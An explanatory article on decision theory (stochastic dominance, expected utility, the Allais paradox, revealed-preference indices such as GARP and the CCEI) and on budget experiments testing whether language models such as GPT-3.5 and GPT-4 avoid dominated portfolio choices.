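# Do language models maximise expected utility? Dominated recommendations and the difference between good advice and imitation

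## What do stochastic dominance and expected utility require of a choice?

Expected utility theory is the standard economic account of choice under risk, where outcomes are uncertain but their probabilities are known. A person who follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible payoff, weights each utility by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest sum. First-order stochastic dominance is a weaker and less disputed standard. It rules out an option whenever another available option is at least as likely to reach every payoff level and more likely to reach some. Economists developed both standards for people and now apply them to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models as advisers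 on portfolio choice.

### Lotteries and dominance

A lottery is a list of payoffs with their probabilities. Starmer (2000) calls this a "prospect" in the survey *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*. Two lotteries, X and Y, might each have prizes of $0, $50 and $100.

| Chance of receiving | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| exactly $0 | 20% | 30% |
| exactly $50 | 30% | 40% |
| exactly $100 | 50% | 30% |
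| at least $50 | 80% | 70% |
| at least $100 | 50% | 30% |

The last two rows decide the matter. X gives the better chance of at least $50 and the better chance of at least $100, so X dominates Y. In general, X first-order stochastically dominates Y if

P(X ≥ t) ≥ P(Y ≥ t) for every amount t, with a strict inequality for at least one t.

Textbooks usually write the condition with cumulative probabilities. If F(t) is the probability of receiving t or less, X dominates Y when F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t, again with strict inequality for at least one t. The inequality is reversed because a lower probability of receiving t or less is better. An available option is dominated if another available option dominates it.

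In many pairs of lotteries, neither option dominates the other. This is true of X and a certain $40, because X pays at least $40 only 80% of the time but also offers a chance of $100. X has the higher expected value (the probability-weighted average of its payoffs) at $65, but a cautious person may reasonably take the $40.

Stochastic dominance compares the probabilities of payoffs and ignores which event brings which payoff. A simpler principle, state-by-state dominance, compares options event by event. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) says that an option should be chosen if it is better in one state of the world and at least as good in all the others. Suppose the payoffs of two portfolios depend on a fair coin. The first pays $60 on heads and $20 on tails, and the second pays $20 on heads and $50 on tails. Neither dominates state by state, because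 the first pays more on heads and the second pays more on tails. But heads and tails are equally likely, so the first portfolio is an even chance of $60 or $20 and the second is an even chance of $50 or $20. The first therefore stochastically dominates the second.

The main experiments on language models rely on this difference. Kim and colleagues used a design that Choi and colleagues introduced in 2007 for human subjects. The chooser has a budget of 100 to spend on two assets, A and B. Each unit of A pays 1 in one state, each unit of B pays 1 in the other, and the two states are equally likely. Prices change from round to round. Suppose A costs 2 and B costs 5, and the chooser buys 10 units of A and 16 of B. Buying 16 of A and 10 of B instead gives the same lottery for 82. The remaining 18 buys 9 more units of A, so the chooser could have had an even chance of 25 or 10 instead of an even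 chance of 16 or 10. For the same reason, buying more units of the more expensive asset is a dominated choice whenever the prices differ. Kim and colleagues therefore measure the cheaper asset's share of the units bought and count a share below one half as a violation.

### Why dominance needs no knowledge of taste

A theorem connects dominance to expected utility. X dominates Y, or has the same distribution of payoffs, exactly when every increasing utility function gives X at least as much expected utility as Y. James Quirk and Rubin Saposnik published a version in 1962. Josef Hadar and William Russell published another in 1969, as did Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy separately. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, forms of the idea had been in use since 1932, but it was not widely applied in economics and finance until 1969–1970.

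The proof is short, and lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic Dominance* give it in general form. For the lotteries above, picture each as ten equally likely tickets, laid out from the worst prize to the best. X has two tickets worth $0, three worth $50 and five worth $100. Y has three worth $0, four worth $50 and three worth $100. Going along the two rows ticket by ticket, X never pays less than Y, and on three tickets it pays $50 more. Anyone who prefers more money to less must therefore like X's row at least as much. In symbols, with u for the utility function, the gap in expected utility is

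E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = 0.1 × [u(50) − u(0)] + 0.2 × [u(100) − u(50)].

The numbers 0.1 and 0.2 are the differences between the chances in the last two rows of the table. Both brackets are positive for any increasing u, so the sum is also positive.

For the other direction, suppose X fails to dominate because at some amount t it is less likely than Y to pay more than t. A person who cares only about getting more than t has utility 1 above t and 0 otherwise. Their expected utility is the probability of exceeding t, which is higher for Y. So if the two cumulative curves cross even once, someone can reasonably prefer Y.

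An observer who sees someone take Y when X was available can call the choice a mistake without knowing the person's attitude to risk, assuming only that more money is better. A risk-averse person prefers receiving a lottery's expected value for certain to playing the lottery. A very risk-averse chooser puts most weight on the step from $0 to $50, and a gambler puts most on the step from $50 to $100, but both prefer X. Second-order stochastic dominance, which also ranks some lotteries by how spread out they are, requires the further assumption that the chooser is risk-averse, as MIT OpenCourseWare sets out.

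### The expected-utility axioms

Daniel Bernoulli proposed expected utility in 1738 to solve a puzzle about a coin-tossing game. The coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, yet Bernoulli thought most people would pay only a modest sum to play. He suggested that people average the utility of the possible payoffs, not the dollar amounts.

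Few modern economists favoured the idea until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in the 1940s from conditions on preferences. Starmer reduces these conditions to three axioms.

- Ordering: for any two lotteries the chooser prefers one or is indifferent (completeness), and a chooser who ranks q above r and r above s also ranks q above s (transitivity).
- Continuity: if q is better than r and r is better than s, some gamble between q and s is exactly as good as r.
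- Independence: if q is better than r, then a gamble giving q with some probability and s otherwise is better than the same gamble with r in place of q, whatever s happens to be.

A chooser who satisfies all three behaves as if maximising

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the payoffs, the p's their probabilities and u some utility function. The choices fix u up to its zero point and its unit of measurement. The axioms leave its shape open. A concave u, one that flattens out as payoffs grow, produces risk aversion. With u equal to the square root of the payoff, lottery X above has a certainty equivalent of about $51: the chooser values X exactly as much as $51 in hand, some $14 less than its expected value.

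A chooser who satisfies the expected utility axioms and prefers more money to less also respects stochastic dominance. Moving a 10% chance from $0 to $50 and a 20% chance from $50 to $100 turns Y into X. Each move replaces one component of a gamble with a better one and leaves the rest alone, so by independence each move is an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) notes the same implication. The converse is false, because a chooser can respect dominance without maximising expected utility, as happens in the most famous problem in the field.

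### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of hypothetical choices, originally in francs. In the usual dollar version they are:

| Menu | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

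Allais expected many people to take the certain million from menu 1 and the 10% chance of $5 million from menu 2. No utility function allows this. Writing utilities with payoffs in millions, the choice from menu 1 means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), and so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

The choice from menu 2 means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), and so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

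The two conclusions contradict each other. In each menu, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in menu 1 and nothing in menu 2. The menus are otherwise identical, and under independence, a shared component cannot affect the choice.

In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 17 of 29 subjects (59%) showed the Allais pattern. That sample is small, but Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, cite a meta-analysis of 81 experiments on variants of the problem. They also credit the paradox with prompting the search for new theories of risky choice. A related pattern, the common ratio effect, also violates expected utility. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance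 of $3,000, even though the second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four.

In each Allais menu, neither option dominates the other, because the safer one has a better chance of paying at least $1 million and only the riskier one can pay $5 million. A person with Allais preferences therefore need never choose a dominated option. Allais held that rationality requires a consistent ordering and respect for dominance, but nothing as strong as independence.

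### Theories that keep dominance and drop independence

Most of the theories that followed tried to fit the Allais pattern without permitting dominated choices. An early one, the prospect theory that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, values gains and losses from a reference point and replaces each probability with a decision weight. Small probabilities get more weight than their size warrants, which can make a dominated lottery look better. Suppose a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.10 and a 10% chance a weight of 0.15, and that value equals money. A 10% chance of $100 is then worth 15. Split it into a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, and the worth rises to 10 + 9.90 = 19.90, although the split lottery is worse. Sarver's lecture slides *Responses to Puzzles* (2024) show that the problem arises whenever the weights of two small chances add up to more than the weight of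 a single chance equal to their sum.

Kahneman and Tversky dealt with this by adding an editing stage, in which the chooser simplifies the options and discards any that are visibly dominated before valuing the rest. Starmer finds two weaknesses in this approach. Dominated options survive the editing if the chooser fails to spot them. Choices can also form a cycle, in which the chooser takes q over r because q visibly dominates r, but takes r over s and s over q because the formula ranks them that way.

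People do make dominated choices when the dominance is hard to see, so it is an open question whether a good theory of behaviour should exclude them altogether. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions side by side. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% took both the sure gain and the risky loss. That combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the researchers presented the totals already added up, everyone chose the better one.

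Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, removes the flaw in the formula itself by weighting the chance of doing at least so well in place of the chance of each separate payoff. With payoffs in order from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, the value of a lottery is

u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] × w(chance of at least x₂) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)] × w(chance of at least xₙ),

where w is an increasing function running from 0 to 1. If w leaves probabilities as they are, this is expected utility. If it bends them, a dominating lottery still has the higher chance at every level and hence at least as high a value. The Allais pattern needs only that the drop from certainty to a 99% chance should cost more weight than the drop from 11% to 10%. With a weighting function that Sarver uses for illustration, the drop from certainty costs 0.1 and the drop from 11% costs about 0.005, and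 with square-root utility the Allais choices follow. Cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision, applies the same method to gains and losses separately and so respects dominance with no editing stage.

### Disappointment aversion

The theory that matters most for the experiments on language models is the economist Faruk Gul's. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, added a single parameter, β, to expected utility. A payoff below the lottery's certainty equivalent disappoints, and β sets how much extra weight disappointing payoffs receive. This is circular in general, because the certainty equivalent depends on the weights and the weights depend on which payoffs fall below it. For that reason the model "is defined implicitly", in the words of Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and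 other betweenness preferences*. With two equally likely payoffs the circle disappears, since the larger payoff always lies above the certainty equivalent and the smaller one below. The formula is then

U = u(max)/(2 + β) + (1 − 1/(2 + β)) × u(min).

Kim and colleagues combine it with power utility,

u(z) = (z^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1 − ρ),

in which a larger ρ means more curvature and more risk aversion. At β = 0 both payoffs have weight one half and the formula is ordinary expected utility. A positive β means disappointment aversion. A negative β, which must stay above −1, puts the extra weight on the better payoff, and Kim and colleagues call this elation seeking.

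An even chance of 64 or 16 has an expected value of 40. If ρ is 0.5 and β is 0, its certainty equivalent is 36. With β = 0.5, the better payoff has a weight of 0.4 and the certainty equivalent falls to about 31. With β = −0.5, the better payoff has a weight of two thirds and the certainty equivalent rises to about 44, so this chooser would keep the gamble rather than take 40 in cash, despite a concave utility function. Departures from expected utility look milder in real people. Kim and colleagues estimate a median β of 0.121 and a median ρ of 0.451 from Choi and colleagues' human data.

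Gul's chooser never takes a dominated option in these problems, because both weights are positive, so raising either payoff raises U, and the formula ignores which state produces which payoff. The chooser differs from an expected-utility maximiser in how it reacts to prices. Someone who starts with equal holdings of A and B gains by shifting towards the cheaper asset only if the more expensive one costs more than 1 + β times as much. With β = 0.5, the chooser therefore buys equal amounts and bears no risk unless one price exceeds the other by more than 50%. An expected-utility maximiser with the same ρ buys more of the cheaper asset whenever the prices differ.

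### From the weakest standard to the strictest

Each of these standards is stricter than the one before, so fewer choosers meet it. The table shows a typical chooser for each standard, with a budget of 100 and prices of 2 for A and 5 for B.

| Standard | What it adds | Example of a chooser | Units of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing utility function over portfolios | One consistent ranking, in which a higher payoff in either state is better | Counts a payoff in B's state three times as heavily as one in A's | 0 and 20 |
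| Respect for dominance | Equally likely states count equally | Gul's formula, β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 | 26.3 and 9.5 |
| Expected utility | Weights equal to the probabilities | Power utility, β = 0, ρ = 0.5 | 35.7 and 5.7 |
| Expected value | Utility proportional to money | Risk-neutral | 50 and 0 |

A consistent chooser can still buy a dominated portfolio. The chooser in the top row would pass any test for the existence of an increasing utility function, yet its portfolio gives an even chance of 20 or 0, when 20 units of A and 12 of B would cost the same and give an even chance of 20 or 12. In the second row, Gul's chooser buys 26.3 and 9.5 units. An expected-utility maximiser with a ρ of about 0.9 would buy the same amounts, so nobody could tell from this purchase alone that Gul's chooser departs from expected utility. Detecting a failure of expected utility takes several choices, although one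 is enough to detect a dominated purchase.

### Three senses of a theory of choice

A normative theory sets out how people ought to choose, a descriptive theory how they do choose, and a prescriptive theory what advice or procedure would help real people choose better. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky observe that transitivity is a natural axiom for a normative theory, though most individuals occasionally rank A over B, B over C and C over A. Tversky and Kahneman similarly thought dominance indispensable to a normative theory but wrong as a description of how people choose. In financial advice, a forecast of what a client would pick is descriptive and a recommendation of what the client should pick is prescriptive, even when both name the same portfolio.

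Researchers get a choice from a language model by describing the lotteries or prices in a prompt and reading the decision from the model's reply. To get a recommendation, they add a client's past choices to the prompt. For example, Kim and colleagues told each model to act as a recommendation system, showed it up to 125 of a simulated customer's past allocations, and asked what that customer should buy in 25 new problems.

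## How can a set of choices be tested against these requirements?

To test for consistency, economists collect many choices from the same chooser at different prices and check whether a single utility function could explain all of them. They developed the method to study shoppers buying ordinary goods, but with few changes it also applies to choices between risky assets and to choices made by language models.

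### The budget experiment

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, recruited 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. Each subject saw a straight line on a graph. Every point on the line was a portfolio the subject could afford, and its coordinates were the tokens it would pay in each of two possible states. The subject clicked on a point to choose it, then repeated the task with a new line, for 50 rounds in total. The computer drew the lines at random, except that each had to meet at least one axis at 50 tokens or more and neither axis beyond 100. Prices therefore varied widely and the lines often crossed. At the end, the computer picked one round at random, and the subject received 50 cents for each token earned in that round. The two states were equally likely in some sessions, and had probabilities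 of one third and two thirds in others.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) describes a shorter version with 25 rounds and equal odds throughout. It was given online to 1,182 adults from a panel representative of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Most of the work on language models follows this version's format.

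A model that reads only text needs the budget line described in words. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 points to divide between two assets and told it what each point would return. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) adopted this wording for GPT-4 in *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, an earlier version of their study. Their prompt had three parts. The first told the model to act as a human decision maker. The second explained that it had 100 points to divide, that the odds were even and that only one round would be paid. The third stated the returns for the round, for example $0.50 per point in asset A and $0.90 per point in asset B. When the model was deciding for itself, its earlier answers stayed in the prompt. When it was advising a customer, it gave all 25 recommendations in one reply.

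Judging the answers requires converting returns into prices. A unit of A pays $1 in A's state, so at a return of $0.50 per point it costs 2 points. A unit of B costs about 1.11 points. A model that puts 60 points in A and 40 in B buys 30 units of A and 36 of B. Most of the points went to A, the asset with the lower return, but the choice is not dominated because B, the cheaper asset, still pays more. The choice becomes dominated only when more than about 64 points go to A.

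Chen and colleagues also varied how the choices were presented. In one condition, they stated how many points a unit costs instead of how many units a point buys, as in the baseline. In another, they replaced the continuous budget line with 11 options from that line. The first change left the budgets the same, so a chooser with a fixed utility function would choose the same portfolios under either wording.

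### Revealed preference and GARP

Suppose a chooser with a budget of 100 makes these two purchases.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Units of A and B bought | Cost of the other round's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 35 and 10 | 95 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 and 15 | 85 |

In round 1 the chooser could have bought the round 2 portfolio for 95 and spent the other 5 on more of either asset. Someone who prefers more to less must therefore rank 35 of A and 10 of B strictly above 25 of A and 15 of B. In round 2 the chooser could have bought the round 1 portfolio for 85, which implies the opposite ranking. No increasing utility function allows both rankings. Yet neither purchase is dominated, because A was the cheaper asset in both rounds and the chooser bought more of A than B each time. The inconsistency appears only when the rounds are compared, since the chooser bought less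 of A after it became much cheaper relative to B.

The general condition uses three definitions.

- A purchase x is *directly revealed preferred* to y if the chooser bought x when y cost no more. The preference is strict if y cost less.
- A purchase x is *revealed preferred* to y if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x to y.
- The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, holds if, whenever x is revealed preferred to y, y is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to x.

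Chains matter most with three or more assets. With two assets, every violation of GARP contains a contradictory pair like the one in the table. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) cite this 1958 result in *Ever Since Allais* as a reason for using three assets in their own experiment.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them. The table shows why a violation rules out such a function. For the other direction, Afriat's approach is to build the function from the data. Give each round i a utility level Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, the value of one more unit of budget in that round, so that for every pair of rounds

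Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of purchase j at round i's prices − cost of purchase i).

Such numbers exist exactly when GARP holds. Any other portfolio can then be valued by substituting its cost for purchase j's on the right-hand side, calculating the result for every round and taking the smallest. The resulting function is increasing and concave, and each purchase maximises it within that round's budget. The theorem does not use probabilities, so it applies to meat and tomatoes as well as to assets, and Chen and colleagues ran the test on both.

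### Measuring how far choices fall short

Almost every human subject makes at least one slip, so a yes-or-no test has limited use. Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures the size of the failure. For a number e between 0 and 1, one purchase counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times the budget. The CCEI is the highest e that leaves no contradiction.

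In the example, once e falls below 0.95, the comparison from round 1 drops out because the round 2 purchase costs 95. This removes the contradiction with the comparison from round 2. Removing the round 2 comparison instead would require lowering e below 0.85. The index uses the smaller reduction, so the CCEI is 0.95. Dembo and colleagues interpret the shortfall as wasted money, so a chooser with a CCEI of 0.95 may be wasting up to 5% of the budget.

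There is no natural pass mark. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, which Choi and colleagues call purely subjective. They instead compared their subjects with 25,000 simulated choosers who picked a point on each line at random. Over 50 rounds, the random choosers averaged 0.60 and none scored above 0.95. The test is much weaker with fewer rounds.

| Rounds | Random choosers satisfying GARP exactly | Random choosers scoring above 0.95 |
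|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% |

A near-perfect score in one 25-round session is therefore suggestive at best, but near-perfect scores across a long run of sessions are much harder to attribute to luck.

### The expected-utility deviation index

The CCEI measures consistency with some utility function over portfolios, which need not have the expected-utility form. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, propose an index for that narrower theory. They start from the condition that holds when an expected-utility maximiser has bought some of both assets:

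[P(A) × u′(x_A)] / [P(B) × u′(x_B)] = p_A / p_B.

Here x_A and x_B are the units bought, p_A and p_B are their prices, and u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more money. The two probabilities cancel when the odds are even. The index also assumes risk aversion, so marginal utility never rises as the payoff grows.

For the two purchases in the earlier table, the condition gives u′(35)/u′(10) = 2/3 in round 1 and u′(25)/u′(15) = 1/5 in round 2. Since u′(35) cannot exceed u′(25), and u′(10) cannot be less than u′(15), the ratio in round 1 should be no higher than the ratio in round 2, but it is 3.33 times as high. Echenique and colleagues allow the price ratio in each round to be wrong by a factor of up to 1 + e in either direction, and their index is the smallest e that removes the violation. Splitting the error evenly means dividing the round 1 ratio and multiplying the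 round 2 ratio by the square root of 3.33, which is about 1.83, so the index is 0.83.

Misperceived prices, mistaken beliefs about the odds and random shocks to utility all enter the condition as multiplying factors, and Echenique and colleagues prove that all three give the same index. If the errors are in beliefs, an index of 0.83 means that the chooser acted as if A's state had a 65% chance in round 1 and a 35% chance in round 2. The same two purchases had a near-perfect CCEI of 0.95. The CCEI measures how far the budgets must be shrunk, while the deviation index measures how far they must be tilted.

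An index of 0 means an exact fit, but other values are hard to interpret on their own. The range of prices in the experiment limits how high the index can go, so scores from different sets of budgets are not directly comparable. As with the CCEI, one extreme round can determine the whole score.

### How a perfect CCEI can hide dominated choices

A chooser who spends 80% of every budget on asset A, whatever the prices, chooses exactly as someone maximising the Cobb–Douglas utility function x_A^0.8 × x_B^0.2 would. The choices therefore satisfy GARP, and the CCEI is 1 over any number of rounds.

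When A costs 2, B costs 1 and the budget is 100, this chooser buys 40 units of A and 20 of B. Buying 20 of A and 40 of B would give the same even chance of 40 or 20 but cost only 80. The purchase is therefore dominated, and so is every purchase this chooser makes when A costs more than B but less than four times as much.

Choi and colleagues point to a more extreme case in the Dutch study, where 29 of the 1,182 participants put everything, or nearly everything, on the same asset in almost every round. Someone who always does this has a CCEI of 1, because the index treats the two assets as different goods, and a person can reasonably always prefer one good to another, such as meat to tomatoes. But here the goods are dollars in two equally likely states, so always favouring one is a mistake. Kim and colleagues give the same reason for not relying on the CCEI alone, and they found that GPT-4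 carried one participant's dominated choices over into its recommendations.

The 80% rule has another explanation. Taking the logarithm of the utility function gives

0.8 × ln(x_A) + 0.2 × ln(x_B),

which is expected utility with a logarithmic u and a probability of 0.8 for A's state. The chooser could be a flawless expected-utility maximiser who has the odds wrong. Alternatively, the chooser could know the odds perfectly well and care four times as much about money in A's state. The purchases would be identical, so no test on the purchases alone can tell whether the fault lies in belief or in taste.

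The deviation index does detect the problem, because it uses the true odds. In the purchase above, A pays more than B, so u′(40)/u′(20) can be at most 1, while the price ratio is 2. Reconciling the two requires an error factor of 2, so the index is 1. Over many rounds it can rise as high as 3, because a belief of 0.8 turns even odds into four to one.

The deviation index is still an imperfect guide to dominance. Gul's disappointment-averse chooser with β = 0.5 never takes a dominated option, but it gives the worse payoff 1.5 times the weight of the better one, so its index can be as high as 0.5. Someone who buys slightly more of A when A costs 1.05 and B costs 1 has taken a dominated option, yet that purchase requires an index of only 0.05. In practice, however, Echenique and colleagues found across three experiments with 3,724 participants that people who took dominated options more often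 tended to have a higher deviation index. The CCEI, by contrast, had a U-shaped relation to dominated choices, so people who took them very often could score as well as people who seldom did.

### Tests that build in dominance

The simplest check is to count the rounds in which the chooser bought more units of the more expensive asset. Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, proves when this count is valid. A budget line contains dominated choices only if one state is at least as likely as the other and its asset is no more expensive, and the state is either strictly more likely or its asset strictly cheaper. The dominated choices are then those with fewer units of that asset than of the other. If the more likely state has the more expensive asset, no choice on the line is dominated, so that round cannot be used as a test.

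Counting dominated choices treats a slip of the mouse like a serious loss. To separate them when the odds are even, Williams multiplies the log of the quantity ratio, ln(x_A/x_B), by the log of the price ratio, ln(p_B/p_A), and calls a violation major if the product is −1 or lower. In an experiment with students, 263 of 1,960 budget-line choices were dominated, but only 17 were major violations. The cut-off is lenient, however. If A costs twice as much as B, buying 40 units of A and 20 of B scores −0.48 and would count as minor, although buying 20 of A and 40 of B would give the same lottery for 20% less.

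Choi and colleagues use a different method, which measures the loss in money. For every round they add an imaginary one that swaps both the prices of A and B and the quantities bought, then calculate the CCEI for all 50 rounds together. When the states are equally likely, a portfolio and its mirror image are the same lottery, so the added rounds don't lower the CCEI of a chooser who respects dominance. They lower the 80% chooser's CCEI from 1 to 0.8. For example, the mirror image of buying 40 and 20 at prices of 2 and 1 is buying 20 and 40 at prices of 1 and 2, and each purchase would have cost 80 instead of 100 in the other's round.

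The mirror-image test also finds failures that counting misses. If round 1 from the earlier example stays the same but the labels in round 2 are swapped, A costs 5, B costs 1 and the chooser buys 15 of A and 25 of B. Neither purchase is dominated, and neither portfolio was affordable in the other round, so the CCEI is 1. The mirror image of the new round 2 is the old round 2, which contradicts round 1 as before, and the combined CCEI is 0.95.

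For two equally likely states this test is exact. If the doubled data satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem supplies a utility function that fits them. Adding each portfolio's utility to that of its mirror image gives a new function that still fits the real choices and treats the two states alike. Dembo and colleagues note that, when states are equally likely, an increasing function respects stochastic dominance exactly when it treats the states alike. In 2017, Hiroki Nishimura, Efe Ok and John Quah extended Afriat's theorem to more general settings by strengthening GARP to rule out more cycles, including those that arise only because one lottery dominates another.

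Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, test expected utility itself, along with several rival theories, and do not have to assume risk aversion. The difficulty is that a utility function has infinitely many values. Their method replaces the full range of portfolios with a finite grid, built from the payoffs that appear in the data and zero. The unknowns are then the utilities of those few payoffs, and each round requires the chosen portfolio to have at least as much expected utility as every affordable portfolio on the grid, and strictly more than any that cost less than the budget. A computer can check whether these linear inequalities have a solution. For the purchase of 40 and 20, the grid includes the cheaper portfolio of 20 and 40, which leads to the requirement

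½u(40) + ½u(20) > ½u(20) + ½u(40).

No utility function satisfies it, whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

The same budget-shrinking method can score choices against all three standards on one scale. A chooser has one CCEI for any increasing utility function, a second for functions that respect dominance and a third for expected utility, and each can be no higher than the one before. Dembo and colleagues use the gaps between these scores to identify which standard the choices fail. Gul's chooser scores 1, 1 and, given enough rounds, less than 1. The 80% chooser scores 0.8 or less on the second measure. Disappointment aversion and rank-dependent utility reduce to the same formula when there are two equally likely states, so two-asset data of this kind can't distinguish between them as explanations for a low third score.

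The measures can disagree about the same choices:

| Choices | CCEI | Dominated purchases | CCEI with mirror images | Deviation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 0.95 | None | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| The same, with labels swapped in round 2 | 1 | None | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 80% on A, at prices of 2 and 1 | 1 | One of one | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gul's formula with β = 0.5, any number of rounds | 1 | None | 1 | At most 0.5 |

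### Mean-risk dominance

Some experiments describe options by their average and spread without listing the payoffs. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models menus of assets, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary around their average. One sample menu offers a choice between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They report that the models almost always satisfy "mean-risk dominance", which rules out choosing an asset when another offers a higher expected return with less risk. Mean-risk dominance does not imply stochastic dominance, nor is it implied by it.

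A chooser could pass every mean-risk test and still choose a stochastically dominated lottery. For example, an even chance of $10 or $40 stochastically dominates an even chance of $10 or $20. Mean-risk dominance does not rank the pair, because the first lottery has both a higher mean and a higher standard deviation ($15 against $5). A chooser that scores each lottery as the mean minus 0.1 times the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, gives the better lottery 2.5 and the worse one 12.5, so it takes the dominated option. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, the working-paper version of Polisson and colleagues' study, accordingly tests mean-variance utility and utility that respects stochastic dominance as separate models.

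Buchanan and Foster's result is therefore weaker evidence than avoiding stochastically dominated lotteries would be. An asset's mean and standard deviation don't determine the probability of each possible return, so in most of these menus we can't tell whether one asset stochastically dominates another. Even if all returns were normally distributed, one asset would dominate another only if it had a higher mean and the same standard deviation.

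A choice that fails a mean-risk test is not necessarily a mistake either. Suppose lottery P has a 90% chance of paying $20 and otherwise pays nothing, while lottery Q has a 90% chance of paying $15 and otherwise pays $40. P has the higher mean, at $18 against $17.50, and the lower standard deviation, at $6 against $7.50. But a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility values P at about $16.20 and Q at about $16.96, and so chooses Q.

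## Do language models avoid dominated options when they have no client data?

In published experiments, language models rarely pick a dominated option when they choose for themselves or advise a client they know nothing about. But the better option was fairly easy to spot in all of those experiments, and people seldom choose the worse option in such cases either. In some problems that hide the dominance, most people choose the dominated option, and nobody seems to have tested a recent model on those problems.

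### The first budget experiment on a language model

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, in four domains. The model divided points between two risky assets, between money today and money in a month, between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. Each domain had 25 budgets, and the researchers ran each set 100 times. They gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample.

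With the risky assets, 95 of the model's 100 sessions satisfied GARP exactly. The model's mean CCEI was 0.998, compared with 0.980 for the human subjects. In the other three domains, the model's means ranged from 0.997 to 0.999 and the human subjects' from 0.963 to 0.985. Luck cannot explain the model's scores, because 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP on these budgets. Telling the model to answer as a young child, an elderly person or a college graduate made no significant difference.

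Someone can have a perfect CCEI and still make dominated choices, so it also matters how they respond to prices. Chen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the relative price of the two assets and the relative quantities bought. It averaged −0.984 for the model and −0.826 for people, so the model almost always bought relatively less of an asset as its relative price rose. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the model avoids dominated portfolios, because someone who spends 80% of every budget on asset A would have a correlation of −1 and still often buy dominated portfolios.

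The good results depended on how the task was presented. When the researchers quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the mean CCEI for risky assets fell to 0.901 and the correlation weakened to −0.053, so the model's purchases were almost unrelated to prices. Unless it bought equal amounts of both assets, it would have bought more of the more expensive one in many rounds, so dominated purchases were probably common. When a list of 11 options replaced the continuous budget, the CCEI fell to 0.843 and the correlation weakened to −0.589. Both changes also lowered the human scores, but by less.

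Chen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar wording pushed the model towards phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" for the restated prices and "all or nothing" for the list. This can only be part of the explanation, because a chooser who split the points evenly in every round would satisfy GARP perfectly. The model must have followed the habit in some rounds but not others.

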